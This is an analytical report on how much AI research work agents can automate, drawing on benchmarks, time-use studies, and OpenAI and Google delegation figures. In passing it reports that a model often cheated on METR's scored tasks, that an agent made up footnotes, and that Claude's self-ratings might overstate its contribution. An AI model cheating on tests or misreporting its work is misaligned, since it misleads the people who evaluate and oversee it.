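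The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

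The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including one that ran on the same model as the agents. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews listed many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but alongside minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't change direction. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer can recognize good research or would have rejected any paper.

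Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had less time than the authors, who had worked on their questions for months. But a lack of time or money doesn't explain the failures very well, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and declared their work finished before the original deadline. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

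Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, although METR found that the same Sol model often cheated on its scored tasks. In the shadow evaluations, the agents gave up attractive claims too easily.

Length alone does not make a task too hard for agents. In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, they rebuild complex programs, including some that would take a person weeks, in another programming language without seeing the original code. They can check at any point whether their version behaves like the original, whereas an agent working on an open research question has to decide for itself whether a failed experiment means that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small.

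### METR's judgment tasks

METR had seen similar weaknesses in June 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and observed it making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize (METR, 2026). METR has also evaluated models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

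In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own work, and METR's staff scored the designs. This is realistic research planning, since the scorers do such work themselves and would have to work with the resulting evaluation.

According to Newsroom America, METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, similarly writes that none was good enough for METR to use. But both also report that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar". METR's wording is the better guide to the result. It indicates that the best models have clearly improved and now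 roughly meet the minimum standard, which is compatible with METR not yet wanting to adopt any particular design.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) also used to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. The test is easy to repeat because a program can compare a model's scores with the existing human ratings, although those ratings are matters of opinion. Recognizing a weak argument is only part of research judgment. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers recognized many weaknesses that the agents then failed to fix.

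Neither news account gives the number of attempts or the size of the gap between models and people, so the results don't allow a precise comparison. Faisal adds that the update has few judgment tasks and that most of its human completion times are estimates. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" isn't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

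### Choosing experiments when there is a number to improve

A December 2026 result looks more favorable to AI. In TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, an AI model or a human expert proposes experiments and the same coding agent carries them out, which separates the choice of experiments from the skill of implementing them. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* describes eight AI research tasks, each limited to 40 GPU-hours or 120 elapsed hours, whichever came first. The comparison group was 24 experts from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

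Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half of the experimental resources, an efficiency factor of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Given that interval, the model may have needed as much as 87% of the resources or as little as 23%. The best expert was also chosen from a small group, which averaged three people per task if each expert worked on a single task.

TasteVal and the shadow evaluations both involve choosing experiments, but Opus 5.5 beat experts on TasteVal, while Opus 4.8 failed badly in the shadow evaluations. The newer model may explain part of the difference. TasteVal also has a fixed performance target, so the researcher can see after each experiment whether the last choice was a good one. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer. If skill at choosing experiments to meet a fixed target carries over to this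 more open-ended work, the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found may not last long. If it doesn't, AI could become very good at planning experiments within a project while people still have to decide what the project should establish.

### Which stages of research have tests

The benchmarks cover the stages of research very unevenly. The table sorts the main ones by stage and scoring method. It includes two that this report has not yet mentioned. In PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to do better on question-answering tests within a fixed time. MLR-Bench has 201 research topics from workshops.

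| Stage | Scored by a program | Graded by people or AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None | AI Scientist-v2's conference submissions |
| Designing experiments | TasteVal; part of AIRS-Bench | METR's evaluation-design task; shadow evaluations |
| Implementing and running | RE-Bench, MLE-bench, CORE-Bench, AIRS-Bench, PostTrainBench, NanoGPT speedrun | PaperBench; shadow evaluations |
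| Interpreting results | Part of AIRS-Bench | Shadow evaluations; Sunlight |
| Writing | None | MLR-Bench; Sunlight; shadow evaluations; AI Scientist-v2's conference submissions |

Almost every benchmark involves implementing and running experiments, and many involve little else. Hardly any test the choice of a research question. Even in the shadow evaluations, a person had already picked a question worth months of work. Fewer benchmarks test interpretation than appear to, because an agent trying to improve a score can often just keep the changes that raise it, without understanding why they helped.

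The number of benchmarks for a stage doesn't measure how many hours researchers spend on it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores.

### How automatic scoring selects the tasks

Coverage is uneven mainly because evaluators need to score agents quickly, cheaply and repeatedly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this restricts benchmarks to clean tasks with a definite end. To write a scoring program, an evaluator has to define success before the agent starts, which rules out work where finding the right measure is part of the job. The program must also return a score soon after the agent finishes, so it can't assess a choice that proves good or bad a year later. And everything the agent needs must be in its test environment,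 which leaves out the half-remembered failures and conversations with colleagues that a researcher would draw on.

MirrorCode shows that none of this strictly requires tasks to be short. But human attempts and repeated agent runs cost more as tasks get longer, so benchmarks tend to include long tasks only when they are unusually well specified. Human grading avoids the need for a scoring program, but an expert needs days to review an open-ended paper properly, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two.

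An invented example shows how much this selection could distort a benchmark's score. Suppose researchers spend 60 of every 100 hours on work that a program can score and 40 on work that it can't. Evaluators turn half of the scorable work into benchmark tasks, but only a twentieth of the rest, so the benchmark contains 30 hours of scorable work and two hours of other work. An agent that can do 90% of the scorable work and 10% of the rest would score 85%, weighted by hours, but could do only 58% of the researchers' actual work. The benchmark would overstate that share by 27 percentage points even though it measured the agent accurately on every task it included.

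In February 2026, a writer at Epoch AI tested agents on three tasks from his own job, chosen without regard to how they would be scored. Agents failed all three. One task was to rebuild an interactive economic model, which would take someone familiar with it several days. The best attempt produced a working website with wrong numbers. Another was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours. An agent made up the footnotes. Agents have improved a lot since then, and this was one person spending up to an hour on each task. Still, agents with measured horizons of around five hours failed a two-hour task that most people would consider easy. *ARE-bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to research by drawing on researchers' real sessions and workspaces.

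Ease of scoring may also affect which skills AI acquires, since developers can train a model on any task that a program can score. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. If this explanation is right, the benchmarks overrepresent the work that AI is best at. The evidence for it is weaker at the level of individual tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses about which features make tasks easier for agents and found little or no support for any of them, which it attributes mostly to the limits of its data and method. METR's suite is also poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because a program can score every task in it.

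## How AI researchers spend their time: interviews, task lists and time-use data

To turn an agent's time horizon into a share of research labor, we need to know how many hours researchers spend on tasks of each length. Interviews, task lists and company records suggest that engineering (writing code, speeding it up and fixing it) takes up much of researchers' time, while choosing what to study takes up little. But fixing code can take ten minutes or three weeks, so even a perfect record of how researchers divide their time between activities would leave the share of time spent on short tasks quite uncertain.

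### What eight researchers said about their work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives the detailed results of Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers and engineers. Each spent an hour discussing their work and how AI might automate it. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Half had experience developing large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. Six mainly did technical work, and two mainly managed people.

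Owen used their descriptions to divide the research cycle into eight kinds of task:

| Stage | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Deciding which experiments come first |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Trying a change to a model's architecture |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making a program use less memory |
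| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training | Dividing computing power between jobs |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for signs of trouble |
| Analyzing results | Analyzing results | Judging whether a result confirms the hypothesis |

Most of the interviewees also talked about working with colleagues and reading other people's research, which don't belong to any one stage.

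Owen didn't measure how long any of this takes, and recommended doing so as a next step. But all eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement a fairly complex training method. Another said most jobs in AI combine research with engineering, and people who do no engineering almost always manage people who do. The more senior interviewees spent less time on this work themselves.

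Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and coming up with hypotheses are very important, since a poor choice of topic can waste the whole project, but their descriptions suggested that they set aside little time for it. Owen adds that this time is hard to estimate because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments. For example, a researcher who thinks of a better experiment while fixing a bug will probably remember the hour as debugging.

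The mix also depends on the job. One interviewee painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and had to check the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. A company-wide average could therefore be inaccurate for most of the people it covers.

Owen comes closest to giving a number when discussing two test tasks he showed the interviewees. In one, an AI agent must replace a model's attention mechanism with a sparse version, which does less computation, then train the model further and evaluate it. In the other, the agent must fix a timing error in a program that runs on a GPU. From some interviewees' accounts of their work, Owen estimated that agents able to do tasks like these might automate half of researchers' current working hours. Both tasks are well defined and have a clear end, so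 the estimate is some evidence that bounded tasks make up a large part of the work, but it is a rough inference from what a few people said about their jobs.

Eight people are also too few to represent the field. Even if Owen had chosen them at random, their unanimity about engineering would be compatible with nearly a third of researchers disagreeing. If 69% of researchers agreed, about 5% of random samples of eight would be unanimous. Owen found his interviewees through publications, existing contacts and referrals rather than by random sampling.

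Two interviewees raised a problem with treating engineering hours as hours that AI could save, which is that researchers learn about their problem by implementing it. One of them argued that when someone does something new, writing the code and keeping track of each decision is part of doing the research well. If an agent completes a short programming task that would have taken a researcher ten hours, but she then needs four hours with the code before she can interpret the results, the agent has saved her only six hours.

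### Sixty tasks, rated for automation

Epoch AI's June 2026 task list divides the work much more finely. It was inspired by O\*NET, a database economists use, which is too vague for this purpose. O\*NET's closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

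Epoch AI compiled its own list of tasks from existing literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into categories and subcategories. The category for running things, for example, has three subcategories: watching training and evaluation runs and restoring them when something goes wrong, keeping large computing clusters healthy and busy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users stable and fast.

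Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, and a person puts them together |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves |
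| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI made these ratings itself and calls them "quite subjective". It suggests that others find better ways to make them, such as benchmarks inside AI companies. It also proposes using the list to survey researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or to sort records of AI use.

Epoch AI's list gives neither hours nor lengths for the tasks, and a task's length can't be inferred from its rating. AI might get a 4 both for writing a plotting script, which takes a person ten minutes, and for translating a large program into another language, which takes weeks. It might get a 2 for a half-hour conversation about which of two projects to cancel.

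Some tasks have no obvious length. Suppose a researcher checks a 60-day training run four times a day for ten minutes each time, which adds up to 40 hours. If she only has to see whether a number has passed a set limit, the work is a long series of ten-minute tasks. If she has to notice that the model is learning more slowly than it did three weeks ago, and remember what the team changed then, the work is closer to one 40-hour task. A time sheet would show 40 hours of monitoring in both cases.

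AI also may not have to do everything on the list. Epoch AI points out that AI agents might not need to summarize their findings in a memo if they can share those findings with other agents another way. The hours people spend on memos and meetings are part of research labor today, but some of them could disappear without AI taking them over.

### What company records count

In September 2026 OpenAI sorted the work of its own coding agents using Epoch AI's categories, which it labels Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. It measured the work in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August the agents were producing more in every category, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning still made up very little of their output.

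This fits what Owen's interviewees said about planning, but it isn't independent evidence that planning takes little time. Researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. Planning can also take a long time but produce little text. A team may argue for a week about whether to drop a project and then record the decision in a paragraph. An agent watching a training run overnight, by contrast, can write many pages of notes on something a person would have checked in a few minutes.

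OpenAI's other observations suggest that the mix of human work has changed since Owen's interviews. Researchers now post fewer questions to one of its main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Employees report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. If so, the researchers who used to ask and the engineers who used to answer have both regained some time.

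OpenAI's November post also looks at how researchers allocate their time, which is a much closer measure of the short-horizon share than token counts are. These figures depend on who counts as a researcher. For its September analysis, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organization, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Such a group would probably spend more time keeping systems running than Owen's graduate students did, and any shares would partly depend on which staff the company places in that organization.

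Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish an index of how much of their research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, much like a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Park (2026) adds in a Korean summary of the index, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. AI therefore collaborated on more than 64% of the work without leading it, doing large parts under human direction.

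The 26% is a weak minimum for the short-horizon share. A task that someone can hand over in one request and approve at the end seems bounded, but some of these tasks may take a person longer than whatever limit we choose, and a person may have corrected Claude several times along the way. The ratings also come partly from Claude, which could overstate or understate its own contribution. The remaining 74% isn't all long work, because AI may merely assist with a short task if it lacks access to the right systems or if nobody trusts it with the result.

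Other studies sort work by length, but they count the users who made long requests rather than the requests themselves. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that individual users gave to Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, 80.6% of users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who had made a request that would take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026.

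These percentages show that long requests have become common among users in general, most of whom are not AI researchers. They don't show how much of anyone's work consists of long tasks. Someone who makes one two-hour request and 200 two-minute requests counts as a user with a task of over an hour, even though the two-minute requests make up 77% of the total human time.

Academic scientists offer a comparison from outside the AI companies. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists in seven fields. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. This mostly shows what scientists find a chatbot useful for, rather than how they spend their time. A chemist may send ten messages about the wording of a paper in the morning and none during an afternoon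 at the bench. The result therefore need not contradict Owen's interviewees, who spent much of their time on engineering.

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. Among tasks of the same kind, they followed up more often on those that required more expertise. These follow-ups take work too, and a log of completed requests would not include the time people spend reading an answer and deciding whether to believe it.

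### Memory, diaries and logs

A study can measure researchers' hours by asking them to recall how they spent their time, having them keep a diary, or recording their activity with software. Each method produces different errors. Suppose a training run fails and a researcher works out why during a forty-minute walk. A month later, she may remember the solution but not the walk. In a diary, she would probably write "debugging, 40 minutes", if she remembered to fill it in that day. Software on her computer would record forty minutes of inactivity.

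Owen asked people to describe their work from memory rather than account for every hour of a particular week. People tend to remember a frustrating bug better than twenty routine fixes, so the interviews may exaggerate long struggles and miss many short tasks. They may also miss thinking that happens during other work. It isn't obvious which error is larger, so we don't know whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

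Diaries depend less on memory, but filling them in is a nuisance, so researchers usually won't keep them for long. A short diary can miss whole phases of a project. One of Owen's interviewees described research as going in cycles, with time spent working out which problem is important before execution begins. Suppose eight researchers are on twelve-week projects that each start with one week of planning. If each researcher keeps a diary for one randomly chosen week, there is about a 50% chance ((11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50) that no diary covers a planning week, and the data would then include no planning time.

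Logs can time many people's activity to the second for months, but someone has to interpret them. If a text editor is open for three hours, the researcher could have been programming or away from the computer. AI agents make logs harder to interpret because they keep computers active when researchers aren't working. The Rundown AI reports that in October 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or almost 46 hours, per researcher per day, so counting agents' activity as researchers' work would overstate researchers' hours.

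Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time, partly to see how far automation has gone and partly to see whether people still spend enough time overseeing AI's work. They judge that this would take somewhat more effort than counting staff or computing power, and they suggest that outside organizations, such as nonprofit research groups, develop the software. For some of their proposed metrics, they expect that commercial secrecy or employees' privacy could be a reason to share the results only with auditors or certain government officials. Good time-use data could therefore exist for years without becoming public.

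Combining methods would work better than using any one alone. Software could record when a researcher switches between programs and, at a few random moments each day, ask her what she is working on, when she started and whether it is part of something larger. The last question matters most for estimating how much of the work consists of short tasks, because the answer distinguishes a standalone ten-minute fix from one that is part of a three-week investigation.

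### From activities to task lengths

None of the interviews, task lists or usage records described here gives researchers' hours by task length. If we have to use activities in their place, the short-horizon share is:

S = x × a + (1 − x) × b

Here x is the share of hours spent on implementation, meaning engineering, debugging and running experiments. The share of those hours spent on short-horizon tasks is a, and the corresponding share for all other work, including planning, analysis, reading and talking to colleagues, is b.

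Here, a short task is one that takes a person at most one eight-hour working day. Owen's estimate that agents might automate half of researchers' hours suggests 0.5 as a low value for x. A high value of 0.7 allows for people who also run large experiments. A plausible range for a is 0.5 to 0.9, because much engineering comes in pieces that a person can finish and test within a day, but long investigations and large rewrites can fill weeks. A plausible range for b is 0.1 to 0.5. Someone can read a paper or plot a set of results in an afternoon, but choosing a research direction doesn't count as a short task, however quickly someone does it, if nobody can judge the choice until much later. Only the 0.5 for x has any support from the interviews, and the other values are guesses.

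With the low values, S is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%. With the high values, it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. The middle values give 54%. This range is too wide to settle whether short tasks make up most research labor. But if engineering is as large a part of the work as the interviewees said, bounded tasks are unlikely to be a minor part of research. They are also unlikely to make up nearly all of it, since that would require planning, analysis and discussion to break into short tasks that someone can judge at the end.

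The formula also shows which data would help most:

| What we learn | Range of the short-horizon share |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% to 78% |
| Hours by activity (x = 0.6) | 34% to 74% |
| Share of short tasks within each activity (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) | 50% to 58% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from task lengths, which conventional time-use surveys don't measure. If we knew how much of each activity comes in short pieces, the range would narrow to eight percentage points, even if we still didn't know how researchers divide their time between activities. The exact number of hours spent on implementation would barely narrow it. Even if an AI company published its researchers' hours for all of Epoch AI's tasks, that wouldn't settle how much of their work consists of short tasks.

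The estimate also depends on the time limit. Both a and b would rise with a limit of three days and fall with a limit of one hour, perhaps by a lot, because an engineer may need an hour just to reproduce a bug.

### A share that changes as AI does the work

AI also changes how researchers divide their time, which is what time-use studies try to measure. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort. Suppose a researcher spends 60 of 100 hours on short tasks, and agents cut the human time those tasks need to a third. She now spends 20 hours on short tasks and 40 on everything else, so short tasks would make up 33% of her hours in a time-use study. But the work is the same, and short tasks would still take up 60% of the hours if she did it all herself.

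But she may use the other 40 hours to run more short experiments, and if she fills them all this way, her share goes back to 60%. This probably happens to some extent, since OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents may explain only part of the increase. A falling share could therefore mean that AI is taking over short tasks, but a steady share wouldn't rule that out, because researchers may be finding more short tasks to do.

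The choice of weights also affects Anthropic's index. If the weights are the hours that people now spend on each task, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index will understate how much of the original work AI does. Weighting by the hours people would need without AI avoids this, but someone has to estimate those hours for tasks that nobody does by hand any more.

Hours worked without AI are the better measure for predicting how much labor AI can replace. This makes Owen's interviews more useful than their age suggests, since they describe research before agents did much of it. The interviews are less reliable about which parts of the work will stay with people. In 2024, all eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, not on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. In November 2026, according to The Rundown AI, staff OpenAI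 interviewed still criticized agents' research judgment but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

AI companies could already estimate how many hours their researchers spend on tasks of each length. OpenAI, for instance, reports success rates by task length for delegated tasks, based on estimates of how long each would take a person. If it made the same estimates for a random sample of all its researchers' work, including work they never give to an agent, it could calculate the share of hours spent on tasks under any chosen length.

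## Records of delegated work inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies delegate real work to agents every day, and in the fall of 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on the results. The agents did worse on this work than in METR's tests. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without help. Even the lowest of METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a success rate of about three quarters on test tasks of that length. Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI determine task length differently.

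### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

METR pays people to do its test tasks and times them. That isn't practical for the thousands of requests researchers make during their workday, so OpenAI uses an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine the agents' work. For each delegated task, the classifier estimates how long a person would have taken. It also assesses whether the agent succeeded, when there is enough evidence to tell. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated human time.

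The first results, published on September 6, 2026, covered January to July. Success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

OpenAI's post of November 18 gave success rates for tasks on which nobody intervened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

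| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so nobody should join the two sets of results into one series.

An intervention doesn't mean the agent failed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes a 25% success rate on one kind of coding as failure on the other 75%, but some of those tasks probably succeeded after a researcher stepped in. The September post allows a rough estimate for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If 13% succeeded without help in March, and these were less than half of all successes, more than 26% succeeded with or without help.

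Delegating a task can save a lot of labor even if the agent needs help. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a six-hour task, 20 minutes correcting the agent (ten minutes on each of two occasions), and 40 minutes checking the result. She has spent an hour and a quarter on six hours of work, but the task doesn't count toward the 35%.

The success rates also clarify OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern" that can do some tasks lasting a few days. A METR-style curve through the two October figures gives about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day task without help. An agent can therefore do some tasks of that length while failing or needing help on most of them.

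OpenAI's success rates for September leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. The effect depends on how many such tasks there were. If the classifier could establish the outcome of 70 tasks out of 100, and the agent had succeeded at 35 of them, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 35% to 65%. The excluded tasks probably include many whose value becomes clear only later, such as an analysis that a team relies on a month afterwards, but these don't count as short-horizon anyway. The success rates therefore mostly cover work whose result someone could check fairly soon.

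The classifier may also miss cheating, and its time estimates are guesses, so some eight-hour tasks will end up among the three-hour ones. OpenAI does guard against results that depend on a few people. Every point on the September chart of success over time represents at least 50 sessions and 50 users.

### Watching training runs and writing inference code

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users).

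The coding tasks may have been longer, but length alone would explain the gap only if they were 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks, because going from 79% to 25% on the October curve takes 5.3 doublings of task length. If a typical monitoring task took a person ten minutes, a typical coding task would have to take six and a half hours. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the agents are also better at monitoring than at inference coding tasks of the same length.

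An agent watching a training run reads a stream of numbers and looks for known signs of trouble. Inference code, by contrast, must give correct answers on particular hardware and stay fast when many people use it at once, and a mistake may cause problems only in rare conditions.

Monitoring may also be easier to get right by chance. If three quarters of the runs that researchers ask about are healthy, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. To judge the 79% figure, we would need to know how often the agents caught a run that was going wrong.

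Looking after training runs and building inference systems both count as implementation in the rough formula for the short-horizon share, and both include some tasks that someone can finish and check within a day. A team that mostly looks after training runs could already delegate much of its short work with little supervision, while a team that builds inference systems would still have to step in on most of its short work or do it by hand.

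### What 3.1 agent-workdays counts

OpenAI's most quoted figure from September is that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents did three quarters of the research.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure is the total running time of all agents, including parallel agents and subagents started by other agents, divided into eight-hour days. For every eight hours a person works, agents run for a combined 24.8 hours.

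Agent-workdays can overstate or understate the human work that agents replace, because an hour of running time can replace many hours of human work or none. For example, an agent that watches a training run for 24 hours adds three agent-workdays, which by itself nearly accounts for the 3.1. A researcher who checked the same run four times for ten minutes would have spent 40 minutes on it. Or suppose an agent starts three subagents, all four work on the same bug for two hours, and the researcher uses one of the fixes. That counts as one agent-workday, whether the bug would have taken her half an hour or a week.

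The figure does show how quickly agents have become part of the work. OpenAI says that before June 2026, its agents' total running time was less than total human labor. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, according to The Rundown AI.

Spending rose even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's possible reasons include more activity and a shift to more expensive models. Use also varied widely between researchers, with the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day in October, almost ten times the median. Any success rate that weights every task equally therefore reflects the habits of the heaviest users more than those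 of a typical researcher.

### Google's code changes

Google's figures cover code changes, whether or not anyone delegated them. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the limits of AI self-improvement, reports that as of September, AI made 91.3% of the code changes inside Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared code) were fully autonomous, meaning the agent did the work with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, researchers had to set the direction, correct the agent over several rounds or rewrite central parts of the code themselves.

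The two numbers are so far apart because one measures who writes the code and the other measures how much direction the AI gets. If a researcher gives an agent five rounds of instructions and writes none of the code herself, AI has made the change, but not autonomously. Working out those instructions could take her most of an afternoon, so the 91.3% is a poor guide to how much labor AI has taken over.

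The 88% measures how people and agents worked together, so it could also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much help the agents needed. It includes changes in which a person had to rewrite a central part of the program, but also changes in which someone gave three short instructions out of habit when the agent could have managed with one.

Google's 11.9% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as good. OpenAI's figure covers only delegated tasks of two to four hours with a known outcome, while Google's covers merge requests of every size. OpenAI also disqualifies a task after a single intervention, whereas Google's agents can get a second round of instructions and still count as autonomous. Google's figure is better for estimating a share in one way, because it includes work researchers would never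 have handed over whole. But it counts changes rather than hours, so a one-line fix has as much weight as a month's rewrite.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are being automated with people still involved. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, although the term suggests AI that improves itself.

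The two statements could both be true if the agents became much more useful after September, or if they had been helping all along while the remaining problems grew harder. The safety report is the better evidence on how much work people still did in the period it covers, because it includes counts and defines autonomy, but it provides little evidence about November.

### The gap between benchmarks and the workplace

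In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared the METR time horizon expected from a model's benchmark results with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He derived the benchmark horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

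These ratios are based on matched models. When Naam instead used the best model available on September 1, its benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same internal figures in the matched comparison, the benchmark horizons there were between six and seven hours.

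Twelve minutes may seem hard to square with agents that finish almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but it fits OpenAI's published figures. The table below comes from curves of METR's type through the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of its limits (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
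| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon without intervention | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon without intervention | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts would suggest. The agents got better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter, and a flat curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

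The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes. If the rate were 33%, the horizon would be 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes. Random error in the classifier's time estimates also tends to flatten the curve, as it does in METR's own data, which would make the 80% horizon too short.

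Success rates at the task lengths OpenAI reported give a more direct comparison. With a slope of 0.6 and Sol's strictest METR score (a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours), an agent would finish 77% of the shorter group of tasks and 65% of the longer group. OpenAI's agents finished 46% and 35%, about 30 percentage points less in each group. That gap is large, but "33 times" makes it sound much larger, because on curves this gentle a moderate difference in success corresponds to a very large ratio of horizons.

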